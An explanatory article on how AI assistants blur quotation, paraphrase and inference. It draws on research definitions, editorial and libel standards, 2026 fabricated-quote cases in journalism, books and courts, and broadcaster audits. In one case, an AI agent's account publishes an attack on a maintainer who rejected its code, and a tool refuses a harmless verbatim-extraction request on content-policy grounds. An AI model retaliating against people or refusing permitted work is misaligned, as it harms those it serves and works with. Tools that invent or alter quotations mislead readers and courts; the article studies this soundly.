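# Teaching language models to keep quotation, paraphrase and inference distinct

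## Quotation, paraphrase and inference defined

People who use language models to answer questions about documents or draft reports often need to know how closely a sentence follows its source. Written English has conventions for showing this. Readers expect words inside quotation marks to be exact, "the agency reported that" to introduce a fair paraphrase, and "this suggests" to mark a conclusion the writer has drawn. Language models often break these conventions. They put reworded or invented text inside quotation marks, and they present their own conclusions as if a source had stated them.

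A model's context is the text available to the model as it writes, such as the user's question and any attached document. Copying a source's words from the context is called quoting from context, and reproducing them from training data is called quoting from memory. Many assistants add retrieval, in which a search program finds passages relevant to the question and places them in the context. A citation is a pointer, usually a small number or a link, from a sentence of the answer to one of those passages.

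### Two sentences about a moon

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) uses the example of a question about the diameter of Jupiter's largest moon. The sample answer, 5,268 km, cites two web pages. One, from NASA, has a sentence that begins "Jupiter's moon Ganymede is the largest moon in our solar system" and goes on to describe it as larger than Mercury and the dwarf planet Pluto. The other, from Cool Cosmos, an astronomy site at the California Institute of Technology, has a sentence that begins "Ganymede has a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)" and ends by describing the moon as larger than Mercury. A writer with these two sentences could produce any of the following.

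| Kind | Example | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | NASA writes that "Ganymede is the largest moon in our solar system". | Words reproduced exactly from an identified source and marked as such |
| Paraphrase | Ganymede measures 5,268 km (3270 miles) across and exceeds the planet Mercury in size. | A restatement that gives the same information as the source in other words |
| Summary | Ganymede is 5,268 km across. | A restatement that leaves out some of the source and adds nothing |
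| Inference | No moon in the solar system is wider than 5,268 km. | A claim that follows from the sources but that no source states |
| False quotation | NASA writes that Ganymede is "the biggest of all the solar system's moons". | Text inside quotation marks that the named source does not contain |

The inference needs both pages, because NASA's sentence gives no measurement and the Cool Cosmos sentence does not rank Ganymede among the moons. It also assumes that "largest" refers to width. That assumption is safe here, because Ganymede is both the widest and the heaviest moon. But a writer who then concluded that Ganymede is heavier than Mercury would be wrong, since Mercury has more than twice Ganymede's mass. A claim's evidence span is the exact stretch of source text to which a writer or a program links the claim. The span supports the claim if it establishes everything in the claim.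 Together, the two sentences support only the claim about width.

The false quotation in the table is altered, because it rewords real text. A quotation in which NASA calls Ganymede "a world of eternal ice" would be fabricated, because nothing on the page corresponds to it. The altered quotation describes the moon accurately, but it is false because it misreports NASA's wording.

### The formal definitions

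Worledge and colleagues split an answer into units, usually sentences. They write *u* for a unit and *Q* for the set of passages, copied word for word from known sources, that the answer cites for it. *Q* ⇒ *u* means that *Q* entails *u*, so anyone who accepts everything in *Q* must accept *u*. *Q* ⇔ *u* means that each entails the other, so they contain the same information. Worledge and colleagues use these symbols to define a series of "operating points" between a search engine, which returns only snippets of web pages, and a chatbot that cites nothing.

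| Operating point | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | *Q* ⇔ *u*, and every passage in *Q* is a quoted substring of *u* | The source text stands word for word in the sentence, inside quotation marks, with few other words around it |
| Paraphrased | *Q* ⇔ *u* | The sentence conveys the same information as the cited passages |
| Entailed | *Q* ⇒ *u* | The sentence conveys no more information than the cited passages |
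| Abstractive | *Q* ⇒ the cited claims in *u*, if there are any | The sentence may also contain claims that have no citation |

An abstractive sentence would be "Ganymede, which Galileo discovered in 1610, is 5,268 km across", with a citation to Cool Cosmos for the diameter but none for the discovery.

In the first three rows, a sentence that meets the condition for a quotation also meets the one for a paraphrase, and a paraphrase also meets the one for an entailed sentence. Establishing that *Q* ⇒ *u* holds therefore shows only that the sentence adds nothing to its sources. It could be anything from a verbatim copy to a conclusion reached through a chain of reasoning.

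Summary has no row of its own. It falls under "entailed", since *Q* ⇒ *u* holds and the reverse does not, and inference falls in the same place. This is deliberate. In the paper's definition an entailed sentence may "remove extraneous information and contract logical steps of reasoning", and logic gives no ground for separating the two operations, because dropping half of a sentence joined by "and" is a valid deduction too. The difference matters to someone who wants to check the claim. For the summary, a reader can put a finger on the words "a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)" and be done. For the inference there is no such place on either page, and the reader has to find two passages and redo the step that joins them. (Worledge and colleagues also timed people at this kind of checking.)

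The boundary between paraphrase and inference is not sharp. "Ganymede is more than 5,000 km wide" requires a little arithmetic on a single sentence, but most editors would probably accept it as a paraphrase. The classification also depends on how much of the source counts as evidence. Judging by its web address, the Cool Cosmos page names the largest moon in the solar system, so a reader who counts the whole page as evidence, and not just the cited sentence, may find both premises there.

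### The test "According to Q, u"

There is no proof procedure for *Q* ⇒ *u* in ordinary prose, so Worledge and colleagues rely on an intuitive test from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A sentence passes if a competent reader would agree with it once "According to" and the source are placed before it. In the original version, a sentence *s*, read as of a time *t*, is attributable to a set of source passages *P* if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". The time matters because the truth of some sentences, such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", depends on the date.

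The sentence must also be clear without the conversation around it. "He was 25 years old" fails unless it is expanded to say who was 25 and when. Rashkin and colleagues therefore had annotators first decide, with the source hidden, whether they could understand the output. The annotators then saw the source and decided whether it supported all of the information in the output. Five people judged each example. They were told to accept an output only if every part of it clearly followed from the source, and to reject it for misleading wording, missing context or even a slightly changed detail.

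The test is strict, but it allows a good deal of reasoning. One passage in the paper gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of the album *Wonderwall Music*, November 1968. It follows that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, and Rashkin and colleagues count that statement as attributable although the passage doesn't give his age. In another case, which they treat as hard, a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the candidate sentence gives 558 minutes for the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is right, but the reader must already know that these three films make up the trilogy and must assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions.

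So the test measures whether the source supports the claim, but not how directly. "According to these two pages, no moon in the solar system is wider than 5,268 km" would satisfy most hearers. "According to NASA, no moon in the solar system is wider than 5,268 km" should not, because the NASA sentence contains no figure, so a system that passes the test with the first wording is not justified in using the second.

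### Relation and marking

How a sentence relates to its source is a separate question from whether the text marks that relation correctly. A source marker is any sign that shows the reader how directly a claim comes from a source, such as quotation marks, a reporting phrase or a tag. Suppose an assistant writes that no moon in the solar system is wider than 5,268 km and cites both pages. Together the pages fully support the claim, but a reader cannot tell from the citations that neither page contains it. Starting the sentence with "NASA reports that" would present the inference as a restatement, while "Taken together, the two pages imply that" would mark it correctly. An assistant can also make the opposite error by copying NASA's sentence without quotation marks, which hides the fact that the wording is NASA's.

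Two kinds of automatic check correspond to these questions, and each misses some errors. A verbatim match uses a program to check that a quoted string occurs in the source, with stated allowances for formatting and ellipsis. Without these allowances, the program would reject a tidied copy of the NASA sentence in the paper by Worledge and colleagues, where a stray ampersand precedes "dwarf planet Pluto". A verbatim match can't check a sentence that has no quotation marks. An entailment judge, usually another language model, receives a passage and a claim and classifies whether the claim follows from the passage. It can assess the inference about width, but it will accept the altered NASA quotation, which keeps the meaning of the original, unless its instructions also cover the quotation marks.

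In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers, each answer receives a numerical score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the reward comes only from an entailment judge, a quotation, a summary and an inference can all receive the highest reward, so the reward doesn't train the model to tell the reader which of them it has written. One remedy is to have the model attach a relation label, a tag that shows whether a sentence quotes, restates or infers from its evidence span. Researchers have trained models on several such sets of labels.

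Some human languages build comparable labels into their grammar, a feature linguists call evidentiality. In a 2004 survey, Alexandra Aikhenvald found some form of it in about a quarter of the world's languages. In Eastern Pomo, a language of northern California, the verb for "burned" takes one ending if the speaker has direct knowledge of the fire, another if the speaker infers it from traces, and a third if someone told the speaker about it. A few languages also separate hearsay from a quotative form, which presents the words as a direct quotation. Others make fewer distinctions. The Turkish past-tense ending *-miş* covers both what the speaker has heard and what the speaker has inferred, so it would not distinguish a paraphrase from an inference.

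English has no required endings that mark the source of a claim. Writers can use punctuation, reporting verbs ("says", "reports", "implies") and adverbs such as "reportedly", but they may leave all of them out. Words that express confidence don't identify the source either. "Ganymede is probably the widest moon" conveys how sure the writer is, but the reader must guess whether a source contains the claim or the writer derived it. Many linguists distinguish evidentiality from the marking of certainty for the same reason. A citation number shows where to look, but not whether to expect the same words, the same information or only premises for the claim.

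### How direct quotations go wrong

In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union asked public broadcasters to test AI assistants on questions about the news. Their *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the failures into types, four of which concern direct quotation.

Some false quotations are fabricated. Google's Gemini quoted a description of the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", but the phrase did not appear in the source it cited. Others are altered versions of real statements. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then prime minister of Canada, on a "stupid trade war", when his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." The evaluator at Radio-Canada suspected that the error came from news outlets, several of which had reported that Trudeau denounced a "stupid" trade war. An alteration can do more damage when it changes the meaning. The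 European Parliament had declared that the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation", but the assistant Perplexity quoted it as saying that they "remain unmet", which turned a statement of principle into a verdict on Turkey.

In another case, ChatGPT accurately quoted the words "balanced and fair" about a minerals deal but attributed them to President Zelensky. The source it cited correctly credited them to Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. The broadcasters' last type of error is failing to mark quotations. An evaluator at the American network NPR found that Perplexity had not used quotation marks to separate verbatim text from paraphrase, and thought this could amount to plagiarism.

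Editors know two further faults that the toolkit's quotation types do not list separately. The first is splicing, which joins real fragments into a sentence that nobody wrote. "Jupiter's moon Ganymede is the largest moon in our solar system and is larger than the planet Mercury" consists entirely of words from the two example pages, the first part from NASA and the rest from Cool Cosmos, but it is false as a quotation from either. The American public broadcaster PBS forbids such composites in its guidance for producers, *Handle Quotations with Care*. It lets producers condense an interview by cutting from one remark to a later one, provided that the meaning survives and the audience can see or hear the join. In text, an ellipsis or an inserted "she said" marks the join. The second fault is an omission that changes the meaning, which can happen even when an ellipsis marks the cut. NASA's sentence,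 for example, can be cut to read "Ganymede is the largest ... planet". Both fragments are genuine and in their original order, so a verbatim match that allows for ellipses would accept them.

Quotation out of context is even harder for a program to catch, because the words themselves can be unchanged. In 2007 the network ABC broadcast a clip of the preacher Frederick Price saying "I live in a 25-room mansion" and listing a yacht, a jet and seven cars. The clip came from a sermon in which Price was speaking as an imaginary man who was rich but spiritually unfulfilled. ABC apologised and Price sued, but a trial court dismissed the case, reasoning that the clip was substantially true because Price really was wealthy. Judge Mary Schroeder, writing for the appeals court in *Price v. Stossel* (2010), held that the trial court should have compared the quotation as broadcast with what Price had actually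 said. By that standard, Price had a reasonable chance of proving it false. The same reasoning applies to the altered NASA quotation, which is inaccurate even though Ganymede really is the biggest moon.

### What editors and courts tolerate

Editors agree that quotation marks indicate a person's exact words. *Quotations and Dialogue*, a Q&A from The Chicago Manual of Style, therefore rules out quotation marks around a paraphrase introduced by "As Robert Choquette says". Editors differ a little on what a quoter may change. *Section 13.7 in the Spotlight* (2015), on the manual's blog, CMOS Shop Talk, permits a few silent changes, such as restyling dashes and dropping irrelevant note numbers, but calls it "editorial heresy" to copyedit a quotation for consistency with the text around it. Writers must acknowledge any change to spelling, capitals or emphasis. If they alter the tense of a verb,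 the manual requires square brackets around the new wording. If the original already contains ellipses, it advises telling the reader which dots are the editor's, for example by putting those in brackets.

News agencies are stricter. In its standards, *Telling the Story*, the Associated Press forbids altering a quotation even to correct grammar. It tells reporters to paraphrase a flawed remark or, if the meaning is too unclear to paraphrase, leave it out. It says ellipses should be rare, and it allows quotations translated from another language if the translation is faithful. String comparison cannot account for faithful translations. The phrase about Orbán was in German in Gemini's original answer, and an English translation of a genuine German quotation would also match nothing in its source.

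Apart from translation and minor typography, editors accept only changes that the reader can see. Libel law uses a different test, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). The journalist Janet Malcolm had written a long article about the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson, much of it in quotations. Masson sued over passages that did not match anything in more than 40 hours of taped interviews. As a public figure, he had to show that Malcolm published a falsehood knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, so the Court had to decide when an altered quotation counts as a falsehood.

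The Court held that a deliberate alteration to a quotation amounts to knowing falsehood only if it materially changes the meaning. Masson's lawyers had proposed that any deliberate change beyond grammar and syntax should be enough. The Court rejected this because reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct what people said, and even a taped remark needs punctuation and editing. It also rejected the appeals court's rule, which protected any quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of the speaker's words. Quotation marks indicate that the speaker, not the author, is talking, so a licence to interpret inside them would "eliminate the real meaning of quotations". Many journalists had not wanted that licence. When the appeals court ruled in 1989, a deputy managing editor of the *Washington Post* told the Los Angeles Times, in *Wide Respect for Sanctity of the Spoken Word*, "you do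 not change quotes and you certainly do not make up quotes."

The Court then went through six passages. On tape, Masson had described being "much too junior within the hierarchy of analysis" for two senior colleagues to be seen with, and Malcolm printed this as "an intellectual gigolo". The Court held that a jury could find the difference material. It said the same of a passage in which Malcolm had kept most of Masson's account of an argument but cut some of the reasons a colleague gave for staying silent, which made Masson seem to refuse a plain appeal to honour. Only one of the six passages differed too little to matter. Masson had said of a change of name that he "just liked it", and Malcolm had printed "it sounded better". The case went back for trial. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a second jury found some of the quotations false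 and one defamatory, but not written with the recklessness that libel requires.

The majority applied something close to this section's test for a paraphrase, *Q* ⇔ *u*, to words inside quotation marks. "It sounded better" passes that test but is still a false quotation under the definition used here, which concerns exact words, not damage to a reputation. Justice Byron White took nearly this view in a partial dissent. He argued that putting words in quotation marks asserts that the person spoke them, so an author who knows otherwise has told a knowing falsehood, whatever the meaning. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much."

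The majority's reasons for leniency mostly concerned speech: incomplete notes, rambling talk and the difficulty of turning spoken words into print. They have little force when a language model quotes a written page from its context, because it can copy the exact words. A model quoting from memory is more like the reporter with incomplete notes, and White's simple remedy for that reporter was to tell the story without quotation marks.

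## Cases from newsrooms, books and courts

Janet Malcolm wrote the disputed Masson quotations herself. In several cases from 2026, writers instead took wording from an AI tool's output and published it as a quotation without checking it against the source. Some of these writers or their employers later explained what they had asked the tool to do and what it returned, which shows roughly where the wording changed. They were explaining their own mistakes, so their accounts call for some caution.

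### The New York Times and Pierre Poilievre

On 14 April 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had secured a majority government. Some members of the opposition Conservative Party had crossed the floor to join his Liberals. The paper quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as saying in a March speech that "if these turncoats have any shred of integrity left", they should resign that night and run in a by-election the next day. Poilievre never said this, as Cyca (2026) recounted in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, an article for the Canadian magazine *The Walrus*.

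The reporter, Canada bureau chief Matina Stevis-Gridneff, had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's most recent public remarks. A spokesperson for the paper told Cyca that the tool supplied links to a video of a speech, along with what appeared to be transcribed quotations from it. The remark was a summary that the tool had presented as transcript. Presenting text as a transcript marks every word as the speaker's, so the tool had mislabeled the remark before the reporter copied anything. She could use the link to check the words, but only by listening to the speech, which takes longer than searching a page of text.

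The remark ran in print on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The next day, on the social network Bluesky, a reader called Iris replied to the reporter's post about the article and asked where the remark came from. Iris had looked through Poilievre's March speeches without finding it. The *Times* corrected the article on 1 May, 17 days after publishing it. Its spokesperson said the delay occurred because the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly.

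In the editors' note, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, the paper said that the remark was a summary of Poilievre's views and that AI had "rendered" it "as a quotation". The corrected article quotes an April speech in which Poilievre said that when a member switches parties, constituents "should be able to petition to throw them out". The editors added that he had not called the defectors turncoats in that speech.

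In both versions Poilievre disapproves of switching parties, but in the false one he tells the defectors to resign at once, while in the real one he proposes a power for voters. The tool's text would have been inaccurate even without the quotation marks. If the tool was working from the April speech, the text was not a summary in the sense defined earlier, because it added an insult and a demand.

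The paper's two explanations also leave some doubt about what the tool had summarised. The spokesperson referred to Poilievre's comments in the speech, which would make the quotation an altered one. The editors' note refers to his views about Canadian politics, and a composite of those views attributed to a particular speech would be closer to a fabrication. The *Times* declined to tell Cyca which tool the reporter had used.

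### Ars Technica and the refused request

On Friday 13 February 2026, the technology site *Ars Technica* published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Shambaugh had turned down a code change from what he identified as an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own. The agent's account then published an attack on him, and he described the episode on his blog. The *Ars Technica* reporter had set out to get exact words, but the article attributed statements to the blog that Shambaugh had never written. One began "As autonomous systems become more common", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

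Benj Edwards, the senior AI reporter who co-wrote the article, took responsibility on Bluesky. By his account in TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), he was in bed with Covid and a fever when he ran an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, to pull "relevant verbatim source material" out of Shambaugh's post. The tool refused on content-policy grounds because the post mentioned harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and there he "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words". He did not check the paraphrase against the blog before it went into the article as quotation.

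Edwards asked only the first tool for exact words, and it returned nothing; he asked ChatGPT a different question. His account does not make clear whether he or ChatGPT put quotation marks around the paraphrase. If ChatGPT did, it misquoted a document in its context. If Edwards did, the model had done nothing unusual, and the text stopped being marked as paraphrase when he moved it from the chat into his draft. Either way, he had the original blog post, and checking the draft's quotations against it word for word would have exposed the error immediately.

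Shambaugh noticed the quotations himself and added a note to his blog saying that he had not spoken to *Ars Technica* and had neither said nor written the quoted words. He could quickly be certain because the article claimed to quote one of his own pages, whereas the reader who doubted the Poilievre remark had to search a month of speeches. 404 Media reported that the site withdrew the article later that Friday, but TheWrap reported that the site removed it two days after publication.

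The editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised in Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) and restated the site's policy, which allows AI-generated material only when it is clearly labelled and used for demonstration. The site later fired Edwards. Writers can follow such a rule only if they know which of their sentences came from a machine, and Edwards apparently did not know.

### Summaries and edits that became quotations

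Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, was a "Journalism and Society fellow" at the publisher Mediahuis and wrote a newsletter. In early March 2026, a Dutch freelancer, Menno van den Bos, contacted the Columbia Journalism Review about Vandermeersch's write-up of one of its projects. The write-up quoted eight people, but van den Bos could not find the quotations in the project or anywhere else. He later found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of the newsletter's 53 posts. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch.

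Vandermeersch explained that he had summarised reports with AI tools and relied on the summaries, trusting them to be accurate. He wrote that he had wrongly put words into people's mouths when he should have presented them as paraphrases, and that some of the words reflected his own interpretation. On this account, the tools produced the summaries and he added the quotation marks. One of the eight, writing in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), disagrees that paraphrase would have been right, because the statements did not exist and so there was nothing to paraphrase. If that is correct, introducing them with "argues that" would have produced false paraphrases.

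Steven Rosenbaum traces the errors in his book to a later stage of the work. *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects what people believe, had been out for five days when Ben Mullin, a media reporter at the *New York Times*, phoned him on 17 May 2026. Mullin asked for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two days later the *Times* reported on its front page that the book contained quotations made up by AI. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, says that 26 quotations did not hold up. One was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, who never said it.

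Rosenbaum had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and had said so in the acknowledgments. At first he found invented material easy to spot, because a link would not open or a quotation had no source. He believes that AI later "fixed" some of the quotations during editing. This is plausible, because a request to polish a chapter covers the quoted sentences unless the writer excludes them, and a model can reword a quotation while leaving the quotation marks in place. But this explains distorted remarks better than invented ones, so it may not account for all 26. The book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, but editors have no reason to check an altered quotation that reads well. Rosenbaum accepts that he should have caught the errors.

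The opposite error has also reached print. The critic Alex Preston admitted using AI for parts of a February 2026 book review in the *Times*, after someone noticed that the tool had plagiarised an earlier *Guardian* review. Cyca, who describes the case, points out that the paper dropped Preston, a freelancer, but treated its own bureau chief's false quotation as a lapse in checking.

### Three labels for errors in court filings

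Courts have produced a far larger record than newsrooms, because judges often describe in their rulings what was wrong with a brief. *AI Hallucination Cases* collects such rulings from around the world. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis, started the database in 2025. He includes a case if the court found, or at least implied, that someone relied on content an AI had invented. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough.

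He labels each case by type of error, sometimes with more than one label. The first widely reported case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), has all three labels in the table. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also generated.

The table gives two counts. One, from Daily Journal's *When AI gets lawyers in trouble, sanctions and state bar discipline loom*, covers the whole database in mid-January 2026. The other, in the last column, covers the labels on the 50 most recent rulings in Charlotin's online list at the end of May, which date from 19 to 29 May.

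| Label | What the filing did | Equivalent for quotation and paraphrase | Mid-January (806 cases) | Late May (50 rulings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | Cited a case, law or document that does not exist | Invention; any quotation from it is fabricated | 611 (76%) | 42 (84%) |
| False Quotes | Attributed words to a real authority that does not contain them | False quotation, either altered or fabricated | 222 (28%) | 14 (28%) |
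| Misrepresented | Cited a real authority for something it does not establish | Bad paraphrase, or an unsupported inference | 336 (42%) | 28 (56%) |

The second label does not separate altered quotations from fabricated ones. The legal research service Lexis plans similar categories for its warnings on affected rulings. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), these will distinguish a fictional citation, a fictional case name attached to a real but unrelated citation, a fictional quotation from a real case and a fictional holding from a real case. (A holding is the point of law that a court decided.)

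False quotations usually appear alongside other faults. In nine of the 14 rulings from May labelled as involving false quotations, the same party had also cited an authority that did not exist. In four, false quotations were the only fault listed. One of those four was *Miller v. Regions Bank*, in Alabama, where a lawyer who had used ChatGPT filed four false quotations. The court removed the lawyer from the case, banned them from appearing before it for six months and referred the matter to the bar.

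In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases. The counts only partly support this. The share of cases with false quotations was the same in both counts, and invented authorities remained the most common error. Misrepresentation rose, but with 50 rulings the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

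### Real cases with invented words

In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, Richard Rollo, a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger, was leading a pilot of the AI search tool Perplexity Enterprise and used it to help draft and condense the arguments in a brief. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. In January 2026 the other side told the court that the brief contained made-up quotations and legal propositions. The next day Rollo acknowledged using AI and filed a correction. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

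This turned false quotations into false paraphrases. A check for verbatim matches would have found nothing wrong with the corrected brief. To find the remaining error, someone had to read the decisions and ask whether they supported the argument. Rollo insisted that the cases were real and complained that his opponents had gone to the court without first discussing the matter with him. Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, replied that there was "nothing to negotiate" once a party had put fabricated quotations before a court. In the letter decision of 1 July, Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally.

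The same judge had seen this problem a year earlier in *An v. Archblock*, where a litigant filed a motion with quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. The court searched the legal database Westlaw and found the quoted words in no state or federal decision, according to Skadden's *Robo-Counsel* (2025). The search amounted to a verbatim match against all published American case law, and it established that the quotations were false regardless of where the litigant got them.

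A search like this can mislead if the archive contains invented text. In *Mata*, the judge attached one of ChatGPT's invented opinions to the ruling as an exhibit. Westlaw and Lexis at first loaded its full text, with working links from its citations, and took some days to replace it with an image. Until then, a search for a sentence from the opinion could have returned a match.

A New York appeals court ordered the lawyer Michael Sanders to pay $8,000, and his firm $2,500, over a brief he had prepared with AI. According to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), the brief contained false quotations, attributed to the state's highest court, that were "wholly contrary to actual law". Such quotations would fail even the lenient standard in *Masson*.

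Courts differ on whether they need new rules. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filings to verify that the legal authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited". The accuracy requirement can also cover false quotations and misstated holdings, which a lawyer may miss by checking only that each case exists. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule on generative AI but decided in 2024 that lawyers' existing duties were sufficient. It relied on those duties in February 2026 in *Fletcher v. Experian*, after the lawyer Heather Hersh cited nonexistent cases and attributed language to real cases that did not contain it. The court fined her $2,500 and, according to Legal Newsline, told her that it would probably have imposed a smaller penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

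### Who is responsible

Editors and judges have mostly blamed the person who did not check. The *Times* wrote in its note on the Poilievre remark that the reporter should have verified what the tool returned. A California appeals court fined a lawyer $7,500 over a brief with fabricated quotations. According to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025), the court considered the use of AI irrelevant because whoever signs a brief is responsible for its content. In *Fletcher*, Judge Jennifer Elrod wrote that if ignorance of the risks had ever been an excuse, it no longer was. The legal writer Garner goes further and treats uncritical reliance on fabricated authority as worse than carelessness, an abdication of professional judgment.

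This position makes practical sense because readers and courts rely on the byline or signature and have no dealings with the company that made the tool. If a writer could pass the blame to the software, nobody whom readers and courts can reach would have a reason to check the text.

Others want institutions to carry more of the responsibility. Cyca argues that newspapers dismiss freelancers to display their standards without examining how their own staff work. Willison quotes a warning, filed under the name of the security expert Bruce Schneier, that accepting faulty AI as an excuse would reward businesses for replacing people with it. The Delaware court leaned the other way when it spared Rollo's firm. Firm policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, more than 200 employees had completed training, and Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee.

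Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, argues in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the companies that make AI tools also have a duty not to oversell them or hide their defects. She accepts that lawyers must stand behind every word they file, but many of those caught had not understood that AI tools invent things. She examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that about 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Such firms have few people to spare for a second check.

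Pfefferkorn's point about design can be taken further. Careful readers know that summaries can contain mistakes and expect to check them, but they take quotation marks or the word "transcript" as a sign that the wording is exact. If a tool puts its own wording there, readers have no warning that they should check it. On this view, a tool that cannot return the exact words should say so or offer a paraphrase labeled as one, and a program could enforce this by copying quotations directly from the source.

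This argument is strongest for the *Times*, whose tool labelled a summary as transcript. It is weak against the tools Vandermeersch used if he added the quotation marks himself. It is unclear from the published account of the *Ars Technica* conversation how well the argument applies there. A reporter who publishes an unchecked quotation has still made a mistake, even if the software made one first, and the two mistakes need separate remedies.

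These cases also give some reason to doubt that instructions to check are enough. Rosenbaum's book went through five rounds of editing, and Rollo's brief had two people assigned to its citations. In every case, someone outside found the error: a reader, the person quoted, a rival journalist or the opposing lawyers. This is partly because a false quotation that an editor catches before publication never becomes a case.

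### What the totals leave out

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and he does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

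Some of the decline may be due to delays in finding cases. Subtracting the four quarterly figures from the total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only about 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures are based on ruling dates, Charlotin has since found more than 200 older cases, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

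Even existing rulings are hard to count. In early June 2026 Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put its warning on 889 and Westlaw on 797. All three collections contain only errors that someone noticed and a judge then wrote about. In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, Clio, which sells software to law firms, calculates a rate of one in 41,000 by dividing about 955 known American cases by the 40 million filed since the start of 2023. Clio acknowledges that the true figure is almost certainly higher. The 40 million also include every case in which nobody used AI, so the rate is a poor measure of the risk to a lawyer who does.

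The shares in the table probably understate false quotations, and misrepresentation even more, because both are harder to detect than invented cases. Anyone can expose an invented case by searching for its name. To detect a false quotation, someone has to open the real case and look for the words, and to detect a misrepresentation, someone has to read and understand the case. Opposing lawyers have a reason to check, but few newspaper readers will search a month of speeches for one remark.

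The rulings also reveal little about particular models. Of the 50 from late May, only six name a tool, and the database lists the use of AI as "Implied" for 39. People misquoted cases before language models existed, so some of those errors may be entirely human. None of these records includes the accurate quotations that the same tools produced, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Measuring one requires putting a fixed set of questions to a known assistant and checking every quotation in its answers.

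## Audits of AI assistants in public use

Public broadcasters have twice put fixed sets of questions to AI assistants and had journalists check the answers. The BBC ran the first test alone in December 2024. For the second, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC brought together 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the second test's results, including a separate count of answers with faulty quotations.

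### How the broadcasters ran the test

The broadcasters tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity on default settings. The 30 core questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?", and were not chosen for difficulty. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster entered each question in a new chat, usually in its own language, and asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible. Some added questions about local stories.

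The 271 journalists who evaluated the 2,709 answers did not know which assistant had written them. They could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know", and an issue was significant if it had a material effect. They found a significant issue of some kind in 45% of answers to the core questions. For one item on the form, they judged whether direct quotations accurately reflected the cited source, including both the wording and the speaker. Of all the answers, 1,053 contained a direct quotation.

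| Assistant | Answers with a quotation | Significant issues | Some issues | No issues | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 262 | 28 (11%) | 65 (25%) | 158 (60%) | 11 (4%) |
| Copilot | 190 | 8 (4%) | 43 (23%) | 134 (71%) | 5 (3%) |
| Gemini | 290 | 59 (20%) | 103 (36%) | 99 (34%) | 29 (10%) |
| Perplexity | 311 | 33 (11%) | 80 (26%) | 192 (62%) | 6 (2%) |
| All four | 1,053 | 128 (12%) | 291 (28%) | 583 (55%) | 51 (5%) |

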